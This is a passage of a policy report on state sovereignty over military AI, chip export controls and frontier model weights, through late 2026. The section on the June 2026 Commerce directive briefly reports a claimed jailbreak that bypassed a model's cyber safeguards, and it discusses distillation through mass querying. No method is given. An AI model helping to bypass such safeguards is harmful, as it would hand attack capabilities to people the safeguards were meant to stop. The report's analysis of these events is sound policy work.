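The 2025 figures come from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the committee. The journalist Michael Klare reports 166 committee votes in favour of the military AI draft, which does not change the overall pattern.

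Most states have continued to vote for resolutions on autonomous weapons as the text has become more demanding. In 2025 the Assembly called on the CCW parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states voted in committee for a text that the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. That was seven more than had voted in committee for the weaker text the year before. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* also puts the 2026 total at 163.

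The most important change was that of the United States. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that it voted for the resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024 and against it in 2025. Only Russia and North Korea voted no in 2024, and Burundi, Israel and the United States joined them in 2025. On the autonomous weapons resolution, India went from voting no in 2023 to abstaining in 2024. North Korea abstained on that resolution in 2023 and then opposed it.

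The US position on binding rules changed much less than its position on non-binding texts. In Geneva, the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty in 2021, under President Biden, and again in 2026, under President Trump. Between those dates it supported non-binding texts and then stopped. Opposition to binding limits on autonomous weapons therefore looks like a settled American position, whereas willingness to sign declarations depends on who is in office.

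### Why states object

The American delegation explained its 2025 vote in terms close to a claim of sovereignty. It said the resolution risked a first step towards "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution only urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and provided for a three-day exchange of views in 2026, with a summary by the UN's disarmament office. The delegation objected to where such meetings might lead. Its statement also referred to a technology rather than to weapons, and civilian companies sell that same technology. The statement is therefore the closest the voting record comes to a claim over compute and weights as well as military AI.

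Military advantage is a related reason, though governments seldom say so openly. Activists told the Associated Press that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons. Klare connects the American vote with President Trump's aim of "global dominance in artificial intelligence". These outside interpretations are plausible, because a state that expects to lead in a weapon loses more from a limit than other states do, but the explanation of vote does not confirm them.

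Russia and Israel have long argued that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The law forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks whatever the weapon, so on this view a new treaty would add little except constraints on useful systems. Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules assume that a person judges each attack and answers for it. After voting for the first resolution in 2023, Egypt's delegate addressed this gap by saying that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The argument from existing law is compatible with a claim of sovereignty, since each state interprets humanitarian law for its own forces and reviews its own weapons, but a government could also sincerely believe it.

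India and Russia have also objected to the forum, maintaining that autonomous weapons belong in the CCW in Geneva, where the main military powers take part, and that a second process in New York would undercut it. But when the proposal to negotiate came up at the CCW conference in November 2026, Russia opposed it there too, as it had in 2021, so the choice of forum cannot be its main reason. Russia probably prefers the CCW because of its consensus rule.

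China's reservations have centred on definitions. It has said for years that it would support a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly, as systems that nobody can switch off once launched, that kill indiscriminately and that change their own behaviour unexpectedly. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. A ban in those terms would let China endorse a binding limit and keep everything it is likely to build, which in practice comes close to an exclusion. But vague terms are a problem for any treaty, and a government may want precision for honest reasons. The provisional description of December 2025 has weakened the complaint that nobody knows what the talks are about.

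### Voluntary declarations

Some governments that refuse a treaty have made political commitments instead. In February 2023 the United States announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which commits its endorsers to measures such as testing, legal review and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By November 2024, 58 states had joined, but China, Russia and India had not. The first version also said that humans should stay in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped this from the version it opened to other states later in 2023.

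The declaration debuted at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague. REAIM meetings bring together governments, companies and researchers, and each has produced its own text that governments may endorse.

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | yes | no | no |
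| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | 57 | yes | yes | no |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | about 60 | yes | no | no |
| REAIM text, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | no | no | no |

Support held steady for two summits and then fell sharply in Spain in February 2026, where 85 states attended and fewer than half signed. By then the texts had moved from a general call for responsibility to more concrete principles. States may be less willing to sign once the wording begins to constrain them, but the American change of policy probably also influenced the result, since several close allies may not have wanted to sign a text that Washington had declined.

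These declarations bear on whether classification or rivalry drives the refusals. Rivalry explains some of the pattern. China stayed out of a declaration that its main competitor had drafted, but in 2023 it endorsed a Dutch text that covered similar ground. Rivalry explains the American record less well, because the United States was also competing with China in 2023 and 2024, when it signed. The technology had not become much more military in the meantime, but the US government's view of international rules for AI in general had changed.

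### The Pentagon's own rules

National policies show what limits a government will accept when it can change them itself. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban any class of weapon, and the department can amend it or grant a waiver without another country's consent.

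The department has also resisted limits from a supplier. In early 2026 it was using Claude, the US company Anthropic's model, and demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its terms restricting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that the law and its own policies already governed such uses, and that a private company could not veto military operations. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can infer from data that officials may lawfully collect. When Anthropic still refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a risk to the military supply chain, a label that threatens a company's business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued.

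The Pentagon claimed in this dispute that it alone decides how the armed forces use AI. It made the claim against an American firm, so rivalry with another state was at most in the background. One of the two restrictions is close in substance to what Brazil, Austria and their partners sought in Geneva. A government that rejects a limit on autonomous weapons in a contract, which it can end, has even more reason to reject one in a treaty. Still, the Pentagon said it objected to who set the limit, and it kept its own directive, so it could in principle agree with other governments on a rule that it would not accept from a supplier.

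### Positions and motives

A state can have several reasons for its vote on a text. The United States voted against the AI resolution in 2025, and in the same session it asked for recorded votes on drafts about youth and disarmament, environmental norms in arms control agreements and the report of the UN Disarmament Commission. According to UN coverage, there were 49 recorded votes on 63 drafts that session. Some of the American opposition to the AI resolution was therefore probably opposition to UN disarmament work in general.

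Comparing related texts from one session removes part of this problem. On the same days in 2025, delegations also voted on a resolution about the risks of AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of these weapons. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, which was 49 fewer votes in favour than the general resolution on military AI received. France and the United Kingdom, which had not opposed the general text, voted no with the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea.

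These governments probably did not want the Assembly to instruct them on how to run their nuclear forces. Disagreement with human control is an unlikely reason, since the American and Chinese presidents had affirmed that principle to each other in November 2024. Avoiding such instruction is a sovereign interest in this report's sense, and it appears once a text names something that particular states own and operate. The states that abstained may have had other motives, since many of them are allies of a nuclear power and had to weigh that relationship too.

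A vote in favor can be just as hard to interpret, because supporting a non-binding text commits a state to so little. In 2025 opponents asked for separate votes on 11 paragraphs of the UN General Assembly's autonomous weapons resolution. One paragraph, affirming that international law applies to such weapons, including "international humanitarian law and international human rights law", passed by 147 votes to none, with 9 abstentions. Nine months later, an expert group working on a text that might become law dropped the reference to law beyond humanitarian law.

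Most of the 163 states that voted for negotiations in 2026 do not build autonomous weapons and would give up little under a ban, although others could one day use such weapons against them. Diplomats in Geneva said in 2021 that a treaty would be of little use without the states that produce the weapons. Campaigners responded by citing the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which like-minded states had negotiated outside the CCW without waiting for the main military powers.

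## How export controls classify compute

Export law is stronger evidence than UN votes of how much a government values compute, because restricting chip sales reduces its own companies' revenue. Export law must also define compute exactly, because exporters and customs officers need to know which chips require a licence.

### The parts of a licence rule

An export control usually requires the seller to apply for a licence and rarely bans a sale outright. The outcome depends on the item, its destination, its end use, its end user and the licence policy.

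In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of controlled civilian and dual-use items. The main entry for AI chips covers those with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), and some weaker chips as well. Exporters work out TPP from the manufacturer's figures:

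TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. These operations are most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a model. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score for both. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore about 2 × 990 × 8, or 15,832 using unrounded figures, which is more than three times the threshold.

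Suppose a company in Singapore ordered H100s in mid-2026. The chip was on the list, but Singapore was not yet a destination that required a licence for it. The end use could still have triggered one, for instance if the seller knew the chips were for a weapons programme. The end user could also have triggered one, because a seller needed a licence if the company's parent was in Shanghai, wherever the chips were going. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) summarises the May 2026 guidance in which BIS restated that requirement.

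Under the licence policy, officials then presume approval, presume denial or judge case by case. A government can loosen a control considerably by changing this policy while leaving the chip on the list.

### From China to the whole world

BIS first required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022, to hinder China's military modernisation. One criterion was the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia made models with links just slow enough to escape control. In October 2023 BIS replaced that criterion with performance density, a chip's processing performance relative to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

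In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on. By then the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and of its own chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). UN texts separate military from civilian AI, but American officials had largely stopped making that distinction for chips.

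The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, went furthest. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners in the first tier faced few limits, while countries in the middle tier would receive fixed allocations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The rule also created a licence category for model weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month, after protests from industry and from US partners and allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The protests by partners and allies suggest that friendly governments also dislike having another state ration their compute.

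### H200s for China

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out in January 2026 by changing the licence policy for such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. The change did not cover Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

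The conditions, printed in the Federal Register (2026), give American customers priority. The exporter must show that enough chips remain for US buyers and that Chinese orders will not take up factory capacity those buyers need. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the exporter ships for use in the United States. This limit sets China's access as a ratio to America's, as an arms treaty might, but one government set the ratio alone. Recipients in China and Macau must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) noted that the US government also raised tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds.

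### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented computing time on them from data centres in South-East Asia, which had bought the chips legally. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

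BIS published a rule against this practice on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Under its central provision, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places also count. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, while other summaries list 22.

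Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group, so the threshold converts easily:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre therefore crosses the export-control threshold with its 758th H100. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same number and puts the equivalent for the newer B200 at 334 chips. The 758 H100s would draw about a megawatt, assuming the same power use per chip as the large H100 cluster described earlier. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would need just over a year to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The export-control threshold is therefore well below what a company needs to train a frontier model quickly. It is also less than half of the 26,900,000 TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy every year without a licence.

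If a Norwegian operator rents 400 H100s in Oslo and 400 in Bergen to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, and the two sites share their workload, BIS counts the sites as linked data centres and adds their TPP together. The total is about 12.7 million, so the operator's chip supplier needs a licence. With 350 chips at each site, the total would be about 11.1 million and the supplier would not need one. If the operator instead rented the 800 chips to a Dutch laboratory that trains models for the Chinese company, the supplier would still need a licence, because the rule also covers work done on such a company's behalf.

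The operator also needs authorisation from BIS if it bought the chips for Norwegian customers and later takes on the Chinese customer, because BIS treats the change as a new transfer. If the operator refuses to show whom it serves, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, to obtain a licence. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

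A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the data centre control has no such exemption. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without this destination-based licence, but it needs a licence to rent large amounts of compute to a Chinese firm.

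| Transaction | What triggers the licence | Licence policy | Exemption for US-headquartered recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to a company based in China or another embargoed country, or with a parent there | The buyer | Presumption of denial, but case by case for H200-class chips going to China or Macau | Not applicable |
| Supply to a foreign data centre that serves such companies | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP provided to them | Case by case | No |
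| Supply to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The destination | Case by case | Yes, with monthly reports |

The new control does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. Under its wording, a Chinese company could rent thousands of chips in Texas. Officials may see less danger in that because US authorities could order the operator to stop. If so, they care as much about keeping compute under US authority as about denying it to China.

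BIS may lack the legal authority for parts of the rule. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to cloud services, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed new legislation. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but the Senate has not. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already required a licence where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre's compute. The National Law Review article describes this claim with open disbelief.

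Within two weeks, without waiting for a court to decide, sellers had told some smaller cloud companies to drop Chinese customers if they wanted more Nvidia chips, according to a CNBC report relayed in Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. This demand is stricter than the rule, which allows access below the threshold and, with a licence, above it.

### China's minerals and chip purchases

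China has less to withhold in advanced chips, so it has used its position as a supplier of the materials that go into chips and weapons. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many observers saw as retaliation for new American chip controls. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most countries, it required export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and other products. The October 2025 controls added five more rare earths and also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) observes that the United States had long used this technique for semiconductors.

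China suspended the October measures and the December 2024 ban for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In return, the United States held back tariffs, including an additional 100% tariff planned for that November, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026). At the same time, BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended US export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on certain restricted lists. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) attributes that suspension to the trade negotiations.

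| Chinese measure | Announced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users or for military purposes | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign products containing Chinese ones | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

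On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of the October controls by two months. A week later BIS released its remote-access rule, and on 17 November China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "to firmly safeguard its sovereignty, security and development interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (2026). On 24 November the ministry nevertheless also extended the suspension of the gallium ban.

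The statement of 17 November applies the language of sovereignty to compute, though the compute is in other countries and owned by other companies. Chinese officials use the same phrase about many disputes, so its use here is not evidence of a considered legal position. The ministry also said that the rule ran counter to understandings between the two presidents, thereby treating American chip controls as something on which Washington could make commitments to Beijing.

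China has also limited its own purchases. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, and Reuters reported two months later that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips. These steps protect domestic chipmakers and reduce the harm a future American ban could do. They also show that a government short of compute may turn some down to control its supply. China might therefore make fewer concessions in return for more chips than its shortage suggests.

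### Allied lists and the Wassenaar Arrangement

A 2021 EU regulation binds all member states to a common control list. But national authorities decide on most licences, and a member state may add its own controls on grounds of public security. The Netherlands did so in 2023 for some of the machines that make advanced chips, while Japan introduced parallel controls. Both governments acted after American pressure, but they adopted the controls under their own laws and can withdraw them.

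The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, is the closest thing to an international agreement on such lists. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China. They agree on a list of items and exchange information about some of their exports. The arrangement is not a treaty, and its founding document makes the decision to allow or refuse a transfer the "sole responsibility of each Participating State". Under the six treatments, this is an affirmed national right, and it applies to computing hardware as it does to every other listed item.

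Changes to the Wassenaar list need consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block them. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members have been unable to agree on many proposed controls for new technology. In response, a group of like-minded governments, including the United States, Japan, Britain and several EU states, wrote similar controls into national law. In September 2025 the European Commission added items to the EU list that some members had kept off the Wassenaar list, including certain advanced computing chips. The governments in the group now have matching lists but no binding commitment to each other to keep them.

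During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, Wassenaar's predecessor, which controlled computers among many other goods. Unlike Wassenaar, CoCom required a member to get the others' consent before exporting a listed item to the bloc as an exception. CoCom was informal and some members evaded it, but governments did accept a foreign veto over their sales of computing equipment. They accepted it among allies and against a common adversary, and they dissolved the committee in 1994, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed. This history fits the view that rivalry, more than any fixed idea of sovereignty, determines which limits on compute a state will accept.

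### Strategic asset or bargaining good

On one reading of American law, the United States treats compute as a strategic asset. Administrations of both parties have tightened the controls, at a cost to some of the country's most valuable companies. When BIS announced a revision of the 2023 rules, it described advanced chips as "critical for military advantage". According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule and directed BIS to issue it. The United States also asks Norwegian data centres who their customers are, which it would not do if it saw chips only as merchandise.

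Export controls can also be read as treating compute as something to bargain with. The H200 decision put a price on a chip that officials had treated as too dangerous to sell. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year after trade talks. On the day of the remote-access announcement, President Trump said of less advanced chips that "selling the other chips is a good thing" (quoted in CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes a general shift in 2025 and early 2026 towards using export controls as a tool of foreign policy rather than primarily of national security.

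The two readings are compatible if chips are separated by grade. The United States has bargained over chips a generation behind its best and has kept the newest from Chinese buyers. China has similarly suspended its broad mineral ban but kept the ban on military users and the licences of April 2025. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), describes the latest extension as a pause in measures aimed at the United States, "not an elimination of China's export-control regime". Both governments bargain away particular restrictions for limited periods, but neither has offered to give up the power to reimpose them. If there is a sovereign interest here, it lies more in that power than in any particular chip or metal.

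Domestic politics also explains some of the changes. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia and was the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, resigned days before BIS released the remote-access rule. Had he stayed, the rule might have come later or been weaker. How strict a control is in a given month therefore depends partly on who has influence with the president.

### What national law can reveal about a treaty

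Export law shows that governments can define and count compute well enough to regulate it. A treaty could borrow TPP as a unit. The tests for linked data centres and ultimate parents would also help, because the user of a chip is often not its owner. The United States has also decided that foreign operators can reasonably disclose who uses their chips. American negotiators would find it awkward to argue later that such disclosure is impossible, although they could still call it unacceptable at home.

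An export control limits what other countries may have without limiting what the state that imposes it may build. None of the American controls since 2022 caps the compute of a data centre in the United States, and China's mineral controls do not restrict its own factories. These laws are therefore not evidence of whether either government would accept a limit on itself in exchange for one on its rival. A government that restricts a rival might welcome a treaty that preserved its lead, or it might refuse any limit because it expects the lead to grow.

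Because export licences rest on national law alone, the Trump administration could abandon the Diffusion Rule four months after its publication and reverse the policy on H200s by changing how officials review applications. An administration may be willing to allow chip sales because it can stop them the next year. A binding agreement would remove that option, so the administration may not be as flexible about a treaty as it is about export policy.

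The record since 2022 only partly supports the view that rivalry alone explains how states treat compute. As that view predicts, the Diffusion Rule gave close partners far better terms than China, and the opening for H200s followed an improvement in relations. The remote-access rule fits less well. BIS issued it days before the two presidents' third meeting of 2026, while the trade truce still held, and it placed new licence requirements on Thailand, a US treaty ally. Fear of diversion to China explains the choice of countries, but the timing suggests that better relations between leaders do not reliably loosen export controls.

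## How governments classify frontier model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt mainly with chips, but it also put model weights on the US export control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced that entry. The first export control on a frontier model to take effect came 17 months after the rule, in a private letter to one company, and lasted 18 days.

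### Category 4E091

Category 4E091, created by the US AI diffusion rule, covered closed-weight models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. About 8,000 H100s running for a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would do that much computing. Officials would have reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). An exception would have let developers send weights to users in the 18 partner countries of the rule's top tier. The control also covered certain closed models produced abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) called the models "dual-use" and justified the controls on national security and foreign policy grounds.

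BIS excluded all open-weight models from the control, on the ground that they were smaller. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, presumably because restricting a model achieves little when people can download a better one for free. The control therefore depended on what other developers chose to publish. If a Chinese company had released a stronger open-weight model, fewer American models would have needed a licence.

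BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, but category 4E091 stayed in the regulations until the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The category was BIS's only entry for frontier weights, and the document that removed it also tightened BIS's controls on chips.

### The June 2026 directive

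President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners with officials.

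The scheme is voluntary. Section 3(c) says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But because the threshold is classified, a developer cannot work out whether its model is covered, although it could with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is in the same class as Mythos, a model Anthropic had earlier considered too disruptive for more than a handful of organisations to use. Fable 5 came with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

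Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access either model. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times. Anthropic shut off both models for everybody because, as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available.

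On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of more than 100 companies and institutions in the annex. Controls on Fable 5 remained in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

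He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with new filters that block more cybersecurity tasks and, at first, passed some routine coding to another of its models, Opus 4.8. It also promised the government access to future models before release, information on misuse and resources for joint research, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The conditions in Lutnick's letter, which was seen by Reuters and reported by the German broadcaster DW, included a promise to look for security risks and address them.

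### A private letter instead of a published rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a company in an "is informed" letter that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without a draft or public comment. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the bureau does not necessarily consult the State, Defense and Energy departments about these letters, although they review ordinary licence applications.

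BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and public rules often followed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) therefore treats the letters as a familiar tool, but the breadth of this one as unprecedented. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress told Lutnick on 18 June that the action appeared to be a "significant new application" of export control authority.

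| | Category 4E091 | Letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Transfer of closed weights trained above 10²⁶ operations | Transfer of, or access to, two named models |
| Developers bound | All | Anthropic |
| Users in allied countries | Exception for 18 partner countries | No exception at first |
| Form | Published rule, open to comment | Private letter |
| Outcome | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 | In force for 18 days |

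The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the licence requirement to foreigners of every nationality. Its other legal ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision fits the letter's broad scope better, but the government still had to show that the transactions it wanted to stop were exports.

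### Weights, answers and access

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies three things an export control on a model could apply to: the weights, the dangerous answers the model can give, or any use of the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But the weights of Anthropic's Fable 5 never leave the servers that run it, so a control on them would not have affected ordinary customers. It would have affected the company's foreign researchers, and Anthropic might have needed some of them to fix the problem.

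Under the letter of 12 June, Anthropic would have needed a licence for Fable 5 to check a Toronto bank's payment software for errors, even though the bank would have received only text. Category 4E091 would not have stopped this, because no weights would have been transferred and Canada was a partner country in any case.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that safeguards now allowed trusted partners "to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model", as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. This wording confirms that the government was permitting these organisations to use a service, and there is no sign that Anthropic would give any of them the weights.

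It is doubtful that that service counts as an export. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has interpreted "release" to mean revealing the technology, and that a user who gets an answer from the model sees neither the weights nor the source code. The rules also exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed export controls, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

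The government's best reply would be that access to a model gives away some of what its weights contain, because a foreign laboratory can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing it. The Harvard essay calls this argument unpersuasive because BIS has said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and the comparison with object code supports the same conclusion.

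Another obstacle is BIS's past advice that export controls do not cover rented computing capacity. BIS took the same view of remote use of software, as long as no technology or source code was transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive annulled. The government withdrew the directive a week later, which gives a court a reason to leave the question open.

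### Reasons, objections and allied reactions

The letter did not explain the government's security concern. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, described in some press reports as the White House's AI adviser and in others as its former adviser, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. He also wrote that the administration hoped to lift the control "as soon as possible" once Anthropic had fixed the problem, according to InfoQ (2026).

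In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that testers, including the US government and the British AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen under a statute with a clear and fair process.

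Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because the government has not published its evidence and Anthropic had a product to defend. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute.

The directive may also have been punishment for Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the directive, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. However, on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request, so officials were not worried about Anthropic alone.

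Users in allied countries lost access along with everyone else. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the G7 as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI, a secondary source. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that G7 leaders met Anthropic's chief executive and other AI companies at Évian in mid-June but did not discuss the directive. RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects the shutdown to strengthen the push for sovereign AI, and cites an EU package on technological sovereignty and a British industrial coalition's plan for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Both were probably in preparation before 12 June, so they are evidence of existing support for sovereign AI, which the directive reinforced.

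The EU claims the right to examine models sold there, whereas the US government claimed in June that it could decide who abroad may use an American model. The EU's AI Office can demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate it under published articles of the AI Act. The American order relies on a classified threshold and lets the US government examine models before any other country does.

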